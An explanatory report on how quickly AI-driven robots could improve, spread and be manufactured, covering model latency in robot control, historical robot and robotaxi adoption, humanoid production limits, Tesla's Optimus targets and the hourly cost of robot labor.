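A step, such as putting one object in the safe, takes a person a few seconds, but even the fastest model needed more than a minute.

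### The speed gap

Current AI models respond too slowly to balance a legged robot in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that this takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models respond once every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With extended reasoning, a response typically takes 15 to 60 seconds.

The models respond too slowly to balance a robot in real time. If a rigid pole 1.3 meters tall, about the height of a small humanoid, starts one degree off vertical, it falls past 45 degrees in about a second and a half, before the model has sent its first correction. To test whether models could balance a robot at all, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model worked out its response. Their balancing results under direct control therefore show what might be possible with much faster models.

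The usual solution is for a small policy or ordinary program on the robot to make the rapid corrections while the frontier model chooses a direction or target every few seconds. Most research on humanoids already assumes a division like this. It allows frontier models to be useful on legged robots long before they can respond 83 times a second, but the robot then depends on a good low-level policy.

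A fixed arm doesn't fall over, so delays mostly just slow it down. In one 48.6-minute assembly run by Jia and colleagues, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time. The arm was moving for 24% of it, so the run would have taken more than 11 minutes even if the model had responded instantly. But delays can cause other problems. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Argon sometimes took so long to respond that an arm overheated from holding itself up, which ended the attempt early. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Astra missed an object on a moving conveyor belt.

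### Could frontier models leapfrog robotics?

Developers of robot foundation models mostly try to improve them by collecting more robot data. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposes that frontier models could bypass that process, so forecasts based on data collection might underestimate the pace of progress. The longer version, ameliakmichael's *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, explains how this could happen.

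General-purpose AI and robotics currently have little to do with each other. Robot foundation models usually contain a small, fairly old vision-language model, which identifies objects and interprets instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters. That part already works well enough that a better chatbot doesn't produce a better robot. But a capable enough frontier model might control robots itself or call on smaller policies to do so. It might also build far more realistic simulations, use existing video to recover the movement data that robotics lacks, or invent better training methods. Any of these could cause a sudden jump in robots' abilities that a forecaster extrapolating from the growth of robot datasets would miss.

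Events since the essay came out in August support the idea of a threshold. The essay observed that new frontier models had little effect on robotics, but the next month Astra topped the RoboDojo leaderboard, 25 times as successful as GPT-5.5. MIT's *Robot-Use Agents* says that researchers used to object that language models were too slow and understood space and physics poorly, but that these limitations are starting to disappear with models such as Astra, which could use any robot with an internet connection as a tool. A software release could then improve many existing robots at once.

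Early evidence also suggests that frontier models can produce training data. Jia and colleagues recorded 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and used them to train Qwen3.6, a much smaller model whose weights are public. On tasks it had not trained on, Qwen3.6's success rate in one simulated benchmark rose from 0.8% to 57.5%. If such data also worked for real robots, developers would have plenty of room to use more of it, since the largest manipulation models in Epoch AI's *compute for robotic manipulation* typically used about 1% as much computing power in training as frontier models did.

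The essay lists the main objections to its own argument. Robots may need so much real-world data that a frontier model couldn't make up for a lack of it. Coding agents had not yet sped up robotics much, although they were already very useful in related fields. Robot foundation models might also become good enough through the usual methods first, leaving frontier models little to add.

A more specific objection, based on the test results, is that frontier models have overtaken trained policies at understanding what to do but are still far behind on precise contact, which is also where robotics has the most trouble. Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：在推动物理AI机器人模型研发* (2026) reports that Wang told a conference in August that robot models can roughly carry out tasks such as moving and sorting things, but that their success rate falls sharply when errors in the last few centimeters or millimeters go uncorrected.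 He called this the biggest bottleneck in the field and expected it to be solved within a few years.

How much better reasoning can help robots handle objects depends on how much of the difficulty comes from missing information. In Leet and colleagues' bowl-stacking task, the gripper's sensor gave the same measurement whether the gripper had pinched the thin wall of a bowl or closed on nothing. The stronger models made up for the missing sense of touch by lifting the gripper and looking, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding. But checking afterward doesn't help when the first squeeze is the mistake. When Claude Opus 5.5 gripped the curved lid of a pen, the lid shot out of reach and the model couldn't get it back.

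## How fast have robots spread in the past?

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. The work was dangerous and exactly the same every time, so it suited a scripted machine. Few other manufacturers adopted robots at first, and Unimation, which made the Unimate, did not turn a profit until 1975.

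The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, puts the world stock of factory robots at 3,000 in 1973, 66,000 in 1983 and about 800,000 in 2003. The stock reached 5 million in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*, a Turkish news report on the same data, gives a more exact figure of 5.08 million.

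| Period | Stock at the start | Stock at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1983 | 3,000 | 66,000 | 2.2 years |
| 1983–2003 | 66,000 | 800,000 | 5.6 years |
| 2003–2025 | 800,000 | 5.08 million | 8.2 years |

Growth slowed unevenly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), another report for Epoch AI, describes a long plateau that ended in the 2010s, when China's manufacturing expansion set off a new wave. By 2024 China had just over 2 million robots, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), while Japan, the early leader, had 450,500.

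China still accounts for nearly all the growth in robot installations. Factories worldwide installed 603,000 robots in 2025, 61,000 more than the year before, and about 59,000 of the increase was in China. Installations outside China barely changed overall. They rose 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

Denain and Rivière estimate that annual output of robot arms, about 570,000 in 2025, doubles roughly every eight years (98 months). They fitted this trend to only four years of data. (Output of humanoids is doubling far faster, but from a tiny base.) According to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), installations more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, which suggests a similar pace over a longer period. Recent growth has been slower. The 2025 figure is only about 9% above the 2022 peak, and IFR's forecast of 806,000 installations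 in 2029 implies a doubling time of nine to ten years.

If the number of robots kept doubling every eight years, it would take nearly 70 years to reach 2 billion, about as many as the people who do mostly physical work. Robots don't replace workers one for one, but at that pace people would still do most physical labor for most of this century.

### Who bought robots, and why

Car and electronics makers have bought the most robots. In the United States, the car industry installed 13,500 of the country's about 38,000 new robots in 2025, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Scripted robots pay off in both industries because their factories make enormous numbers of nearly identical products.

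A common rule of thumb is that a complete installation of a scripted robot, with its grippers, fixtures, safety fencing and programming, costs about three times as much as the arm alone. A factory that makes 200 different parts in small batches would have to pay for much of this again for each part. Small firms therefore rarely buy robots. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms and found that about 2% used robots. Those firms employed roughly 16% of workers, because most of them were large. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that only about 1% of French manufacturing firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms had 20% of manufacturing jobs.

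Robot use varies as much between countries as between firms. South Korea has 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Singapore has 873, Germany has 469, and the world average is 152. China has the most robots in total, mostly because its workforce is so large. It had only 166 per 10,000 employees in an earlier set of IFR figures, published by I-Connect007.

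Aging explains part of the difference. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots, and that aging alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries. They argue that middle-aged workers do most manual production work, so employers automate when there are fewer of them. Causation could run the other way, for instance if automation discouraged young people from moving to a country. To rule that out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from decades earlier to predict aging, and the relationship held.

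Government policy matters too, though its effect is harder to measure. IFR credits the growth of robots in China to a national robotics strategy that began about ten years ago. But China's manufacturing was also expanding and its workforce was aging, so it is unclear how many of those robots its factories would have bought without the strategy.

### How long other technologies took

Robots have not spread unusually slowly by historical standards. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated how 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than old ones.

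The 45-year average is the delay before a technology first arrives in a country, and widespread use takes longer. In later work, Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a new technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they use it. The sample includes only technologies that succeeded, so applying the average to general-purpose robots assumes that they will work well enough to spread.

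Tractors are a closer comparison, since they replaced physical work done by horses and people. Fewer than 4% of American farms had one in 1920, and only about 23% had one in 1940. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, the economists Manuelli and Seshadri argued that farmers had good reasons to wait, because early tractors were much worse than later ones and farm wages were low during the Depression. If they are right, machines spread slowly mostly because they aren't good or cheap enough yet, and a robot that was clearly better than a worker could spread quickly.

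Electric motors spread slowly through American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and took another two decades to supply half. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories first used a large electric motor to replace the steam engine, which brought little benefit. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Factory owners often put off these changes until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

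### Robotaxis

Driving is the only difficult physical skill that machines have recently learned and now use to serve the public on a large scale. The modern history of driverless cars starts with races that DARPA held before its 2015 contest for disaster robots.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | No car finishes a 142-mile desert course, and the best covers about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | Five cars finish a 132-mile desert course |
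| November 2007 | Six cars finish a course in a mock town with other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project, later called Waymo |
| October 2015 | Google gives a blind man a ride on public roads in Austin with nobody else in the car |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts a paid service near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides without safety drivers to the public there |
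| May 2024 | Waymo provides about 50,000 paid rides a week |
| March 2026 | Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week |

People close to the technology expected self-driving cars to spread much faster. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the public would be able to use them within five years. In 2015 the head of Google's self-driving project, Chris Urmson, said he hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving license. In 2018 Waymo announced an order of up to 20,000 Jaguars for the first two years of production, which it said could make a million trips a day. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Brin came closest, since the public could ride in part of the Phoenix area three years after his deadline. Waymo now provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of what it said the Jaguars could do.

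The forecasters underestimated the work needed to handle rare events, such as when a Google car encountered a person in a wheelchair chasing a duck across the road. Proving that a car handles them safely takes a long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of American drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock.

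A larger fleet solves this problem. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, so they cover 275 million in less than a year and a half. Less serious crashes happen often enough to compare much sooner. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million miles than human drivers. But regulators had to let thousands of cars onto the roads before most of this evidence existed.

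Regulators have approved robotaxis in stages. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers. They can also withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

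California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026, 17 years after the project began. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state acted after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had happened in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, and the company also stopped freeway rides in its other cities.

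Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly once it worked. Rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, a doubling time of less than seven months (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). Over the same period the company went from a couple of markets to ten, and it has since reached 15 (Infobae, *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos*, 2026). But it is still much smaller than Uber, with 15 million rides in 2025 (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026) compared with Uber's 13.5 billion trips.

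Growth also seems to have slowed in California, Waymo's largest state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double about every 20 months. The comparison isn't perfect, because Waymo had paused freeway rides from May to the end of July. The cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter without a rider, and stopped for help from remote staff about once every 200 miles.

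It is also unclear whether Waymo pays for itself. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, reports its results as part of a division that includes other ventures. That division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Part of the loss comes from expansion and part from the other ventures, so the figures don't show whether Waymo makes money in an established city.

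### Are these good base rates?

The argument against using industrial robots as a base rate is that most of their cost came from preparing the workplace. If a general-purpose robot could learn a job from a few demonstrations and work without changes to the workplace, many of the 98% of American firms without robots could become customers. The past adoption rate would then mostly reflect how many firms had enough repetitive work to justify rebuilding a production line.

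Robots that need little preparation have spread faster. IFR reports that sales of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, a rate that would double sales in a little over three years. Nearly half of these robots moved goods. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, with output doubling every three and a half years. But a robot vacuum is cheap, and it doesn't matter much if it misses a corner. A robot with arms would have to meet a higher standard before its flexibility made much difference to sales, and its price would have to compare well with wages.

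Robotaxis also need no rebuilding, since they use ordinary roads, and their passengers have almost nothing to learn. Getting from Google's first tests to driverless rides for the public still took 11 years, which suggests that reliability problems alone can delay a robot for a long time, even if it fits into existing surroundings.

Driving is an unusually dangerous task for a machine to learn to do reliably. A car at highway speed can kill someone in a second, while a robot folding towels behind a barrier in a commercial laundry does little harm if it drops one. Companies should be able to put such robots to work earlier and improve them on the job. Lifting an elderly person out of bed or working around small children is closer to driving in its danger. A heavy two-legged robot adds another risk because it falls over when its power is cut.

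Waymo also handles the difficult parts of ownership. It owns or manages the fleet, employs the remote staff, arranges cleaning and repairs, and deals with the consequences of a crash. A restaurant that bought a kitchen robot would need someone to repair it during busy hours, and an insurer would have to decide who pays if it burned a cook. Renting out robots with service included would solve much of this, but the rental company would need technicians in every town it served, as Waymo needs depots.

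Reorganization is less of an obstacle if robots can take over one person's job at a time, as humanoids are supposed to do by using the same tools, stairs and doorways as people. Experience with electric motors suggests that the first gains would be modest, and that larger ones would come when businesses redesigned the work around machines that can run all night. So robots might enter workplaces quickly but take much longer to change how much those workplaces produce.

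A forecast that uses robotaxis as a precedent depends on the starting point. Driving took about 16 and a half years to get from DARPA's first race, in 2004, to driverless rides for the public, and 22 years to reach 500,000 rides a week. If general-purpose robots take as long, counting from DARPA's 2015 contest for disaster robots, they will reach the equivalent stages in about 2032 and 2037. But the robots in that contest were largely teleoperated, whereas the cars in the 2004 race drove themselves. Counting from the release of π0 in late 2024 gives about 2041 and 2046.

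## How quickly could capable robots be manufactured?

Earlier robots spread slowly partly because few firms had much use for them. A robot that could do most physical jobs would at first have far more buyers than manufacturers could supply, so its spread would depend on how fast they could build it. Unlike software, which anyone can copy in seconds, each robot needs motors, gears, sensors and a factory to assemble them.

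Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how long this would take, assuming that ordinary engineers, managers and workers would run the factories. They mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are already at work.

### Output in 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
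| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière trust that trend least. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because current models can do little useful work, and that demand is limited. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance.

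Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require 625 times the output of 2025, or about 9.3 doublings. Each extra month in the doubling time would therefore delay reaching that level by about nine months.

| Doubling time | Years to go from 16,000 to 10 million a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 |
| 9 months | 7.0 |
| 1 year | 9.3 |
| 2 years | 18.6 |

Output would reach 10 million robots a year around 2030 in the fastest case and around 2044 in the slowest. Even at that rate, robots could not take over most physical work. If each lasted three years, the world would have 30 million robots. If each did the work of three people, they would replace 90 million workers, or less than 5% of the roughly 2 billion people who do mostly physical work.

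The current trend implies about 64,000 humanoids in 2026, and the leading companies have planned for rapid growth. Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 in 2025 and was aiming for up to 20,000 in 2026. Figure said in 2025 that the first production line at its own factory could make 12,000 a year. Boston Dynamics plans a plant for 30,000 a year, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026), an article on the electric vehicle news site Electrek.

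Plans and capacity can be very different from output. Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, has a factory with a stated target of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière put its output at between 150 and 500.

Investment banks' forecasts imply slower growth than the current trend. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that manufacturers would ship about 250,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America forecast in 2025 that they would ship about a million. Growth from 16,000 in 2025 to those figures implies doubling times of about 15 and 10 months. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that people would be using more than a billion humanoids by 2050. All three are forecasts of sales, so they include a guess about what the robots will be able to do.

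### How fast production grows in an emergency

If robots suddenly became much more useful, manufacturers would have far more money and a much stronger reason to expand. Denain and Rivière looked for past cases where a sudden rise in demand, mostly because of war, forced factories to make much more of a complex product. They compared how fast output grew each year before and after demand rose.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Increase |
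|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 times |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 times |

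One estimate is that a shock speeds up yearly growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out drones, where the change was smallest, and rubber, an industry the United States built from almost nothing in four years.

They then imagined that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. By then, they assumed, the doubling time for humanoids will have slowed to about nine months and output will be about 200,000 a year. A nine-month doubling time means that output multiplies by 2.5 each year. Speeding that up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5 to 5.5 times a year, and three years of it gives:

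200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million humanoids a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million humanoids a year

This roughly reproduces their range of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They are unsure whether the wartime comparison is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace a large share of manual labor would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would spend more to solve each problem. But a government at war can order whole industries to switch products, as happened with American car factories.

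### Factories and gearboxes

Precedents don't show which part of the process would hold robots back, so Denain and Rivière also looked at factories and components.

Tesla began making trial cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground on its factory there. Denain and Rivière think a company could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there is faster. Ford took eight to ten months to switch 3 million square feet of factory space in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles.

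One estimate of the factory space humanoids need is based on Agility's plant, assuming it eventually makes 60% of its target. That gives 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. By this estimate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. The car industry employs millions, so a shortage of workers is unlikely to be the main problem. The space estimate is less certain because it is based on a plant that was making at most 500 robots a year.

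Parts are a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each component with the number that one humanoid needs.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
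| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

A reducer is a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Suppliers make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the calculation uses six, which gives the limit of 500,000. It also uses four cycloidal reducers, and suppliers make about 2 million of those a year, which gives the same limit.

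The estimated limit of half a million humanoids is about 30 times 2025 output, so reducers are not yet limiting production. The true limit is lower because the estimate leaves no reducers for factory robots or other machines. More dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Simple grippers would avoid this increase and are probably good enough for warehouses.

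Suppliers can make more reducers. The parts must be accurate to a few micrometers, but they don't need the clean rooms that chips require, and Chinese companies are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million. The larger increase is the weakest part of the estimate because it goes well beyond suppliers' existing plans.

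Their final estimate for humanoids is lower than the one based on wartime growth, because factories and suppliers would spend much of 2028 adding capacity. If the shock comes at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusual success with reducers, and probably giving the robots simple hands. Their central estimate for four-legged robots, which need fewer small precision parts, is 8 to 15 million a year. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits, partly because companies can make drones without purpose-built factories.

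### A billion robots a year from car factories?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reached a much higher number. He argued that robots able to do human jobs would cost so little to run that demand could quickly reach a billion a year. He then asked whether existing car factories could make that many, using the weight of what they produce:

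90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots a year

1.7 billion × 50% ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for what the factories would lose by converting. Todd rounded the result to a billion and thought it might take less than five years. He presented this as a rough estimate and asked readers who knew about manufacturing to correct it.

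The calculation assumes that a factory's output depends on weight, which makes one car equivalent to about nine robots after the allowance. Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures make one car equivalent to about one robot, which would reduce the total from 840 million to about 80 million. A robot is lighter than a car, but it has many small joints to assemble and test, and that work does not shrink in proportion to weight.

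Tesla is planning for a ratio close to Todd's. Its Model S and Model X line in Fremont, California, could make 100,000 cars a year, and Tesla says the line that replaced it will make a million robots a year. If the new line comes close to that, floor space will look like a much smaller obstacle.

Parts would still be a bottleneck. A reader who commented on Todd's essay argued that the factory itself rarely is, because a car plant depends on tiers of suppliers that make its motors, pumps and seats. The component figures support this. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what suppliers make now, and about 220 times the current output of servo motors. At around 2 kilowatt-hours each, their batteries would take the world's entire current battery production.

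The same reader thought that robots were closer to surgical robots or chip-making machines than to cars, since every joint needs precise assembly and every finished robot needs calibration. The reader therefore expected the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. This seems too pessimistic, because the reader assumed 240 degrees of freedom, several times as many as current humanoids have, and Chinese companies already make humanoids by the thousand.

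Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means multiplying output by ten every year, and even synthetic rubber output grew only by a factor of 4.65 a year. Starting from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, reaching a billion by the end of 2032 would take growth by a factor of 5.5 a year. That is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière's precedents suggest, and it would have to last two years longer than in their scenario.

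Todd also considered the case where car factories are unsuitable. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, a new industry that doubled its output every year would take 17 years to reach a billion a year. At 30% annual growth, which he says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44. He expects advanced AI to shorten these times considerably. Without that help, a billion robots a year is more plausible as an eventual output than as a forecast for five years after robots become capable.

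### Tesla's targets and what it has made

Tesla has set the most ambitious production targets for a humanoid robot, which it calls Optimus. Every major target since 2022 has slipped, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production*. Reports from the time, including Electrek (2024), Sun (2025) and Tesla North's *Tesla Begins Building Massive Optimus Robot Factory at Giga Texas* (2025), show how the targets moved.

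| Date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Robot ready for production by 2023 | Missed |
| First half of 2024 | Sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | No sales |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | Several hundred robots in 2025, and outside deliveries now planned for late 2027 |
| Early 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025, with about 1,000 doing productive work | Several hundred robots, none doing useful work |
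| March 2025 | At least 5,000 robots in 2025 | Abandoned by the summer because of problems with the hands |
| November 2025 | A rate of 1 million a year at Fremont by late 2026 | Production has started, but that rate is at least a year away |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, with outside deliveries starting around then | Not yet due |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in mid-2024 that the company would sell robots to other companies within about 18 months, and in October 2026 he was still promising those sales, this time within about 14 months.

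Tesla announced on October 21, 2026 that the first production-quality Optimus robots had come off its Fremont line. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the company cleared out the old car line in 46 days. The last cars left that line in early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), so the whole conversion took at most five and a half months. That was longer than the four months Musk had hoped for, but shorter than the six to ten months Denain and Rivière allow for converting an American plant.

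Tesla has not disclosed how many robots the line has made, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that the company's quarterly report contained no number. In April, Musk called the 2026 production rate "literally impossible to predict" because Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and production can go only as fast as the most troublesome one allows. Electrek nevertheless reported that Tesla's 2026 target was 50,000 to 100,000 robots, more humanoids than the whole world made in 2025.

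ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, a rate of just over a million a year. That is twice as many humanoids as the world's current reducer output could supply, and five times what Denain and Rivière expect all manufacturers together to be making by then. Tesla's design may need a different mix of parts, and Tesla approved three Chinese companies as mass-production suppliers in September, but those suppliers would have to expand as quickly as Tesla does.

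Musk has been less definite about the date, telling investors that reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla reportedly has an internal goal of more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. Even if it meets that goal, output would have to grow 20-fold in the following year, doubling about every three months. A single line can grow faster than an industry because the equipment is already in place, but Tesla's history is a reason to allow for delays. The company planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 but reached that rate only in the summer of 2018, even though it already had experience making cars (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

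The hand is still the hardest part of the robot. In Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk's target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, Musk calls it "shockingly difficult" and gives the example of driving a small self-tapping screw into wood, which takes precision and force at the same time. Touch sensors also have to bend with the fingertip without breaking after a few thousand uses. A robot that gripped something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would use them 7,200 times, so a sensor that fragile might not last a day. XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems with hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

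The small, strong motors in a robot's arms need permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China dominates their supply. Musk said that Chinese export restrictions had delayed Optimus by two or three months, during which Tesla "had robots with no arms". He wants to make all the parts in the United States, which would require building a supply chain that barely exists there.

American companies currently depend heavily on Chinese parts. In March, Nvidia's chief executive showed off a walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, with neck and leg components from the Chinese company Unitree (Huang, 2026, *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots*). Tesla was assembling a team in China at the time to work with suppliers of motors, sensors and other parts. Denain and Rivière's limits are based on the whole world's output, so they would be too high for an American factory if China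 stopped exporting.

Tesla has no fleet of working robots to learn from, so it plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 of its first robots into what it calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practice tasks and record training data instead of going to work. At 1,000 a week, filling the Academy would take the line's entire output for 10 to 20 weeks. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. Tesla is therefore installing equipment for a million robots a year before it has a robot that outside customers can use.

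## When does a robot cost less than a worker?

A robot's price is a poor guide to the cost of its work. An employer pays a worker mostly for hours worked, but a robot's owner pays for the machine even when it is idle, and also pays people to install it, repair it and help it when it gets stuck.

### The cost of an hour's work

To compare a robot with a worker, add up what each hour of the robot's time costs and divide by its speed:

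cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase + maintenance + energy + computing + supervision + integration) ÷ speed

Every item in the brackets is a cost per hour that the robot works. Integration is the cost of fitting the robot into the workplace, spread over the robot's working life. Speed is the robot's output relative to a person's, so 0.4 means the robot works at 40% of human speed.

Suppose a robot costs $25,000 and works 16 hours a day for three years, or 17,520 hours. The purchase price comes to $1.43 an hour. Maintenance at a third of that price each year adds another $1.43, and a supervisor who earns $25 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $2.50, for a total of $5.35 an hour. If the robot does about 40% as much work per hour as a person, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs about $13. If the supervisor can look after only two robots, it costs about $38.

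Energy, computing and integration add to these costs. Todd's figures for Tesla's Optimus imply that energy costs only about 3 cents an hour. Integration would add nearly $3 per human-equivalent hour if it cost $20,000. Computing costs almost nothing for a small policy that runs on the robot itself, but frontier models that controlled robot arms directly in tests cost between $5 and $245 an hour.

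Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the example | Ten robots per supervisor | Two robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13 | $38 |
| Price falls by half | $10 | $35 |
| Robot works 8 hours a day instead of 16 | $21 | $46 |
| Speed doubles to 80% | $7 | $19 |
| Robot and its maintenance are free | $6 | $31 |

If robots work at 40% of human speed and each supervisor oversees two, even free robots cost more than a $25-an-hour worker for the same amount of work. The two robots together do 80% of one person's work, so the employer would get more done by having the supervisor do the job. Robots can save money only if the number per supervisor, multiplied by their speed as a fraction of human speed, is more than one.

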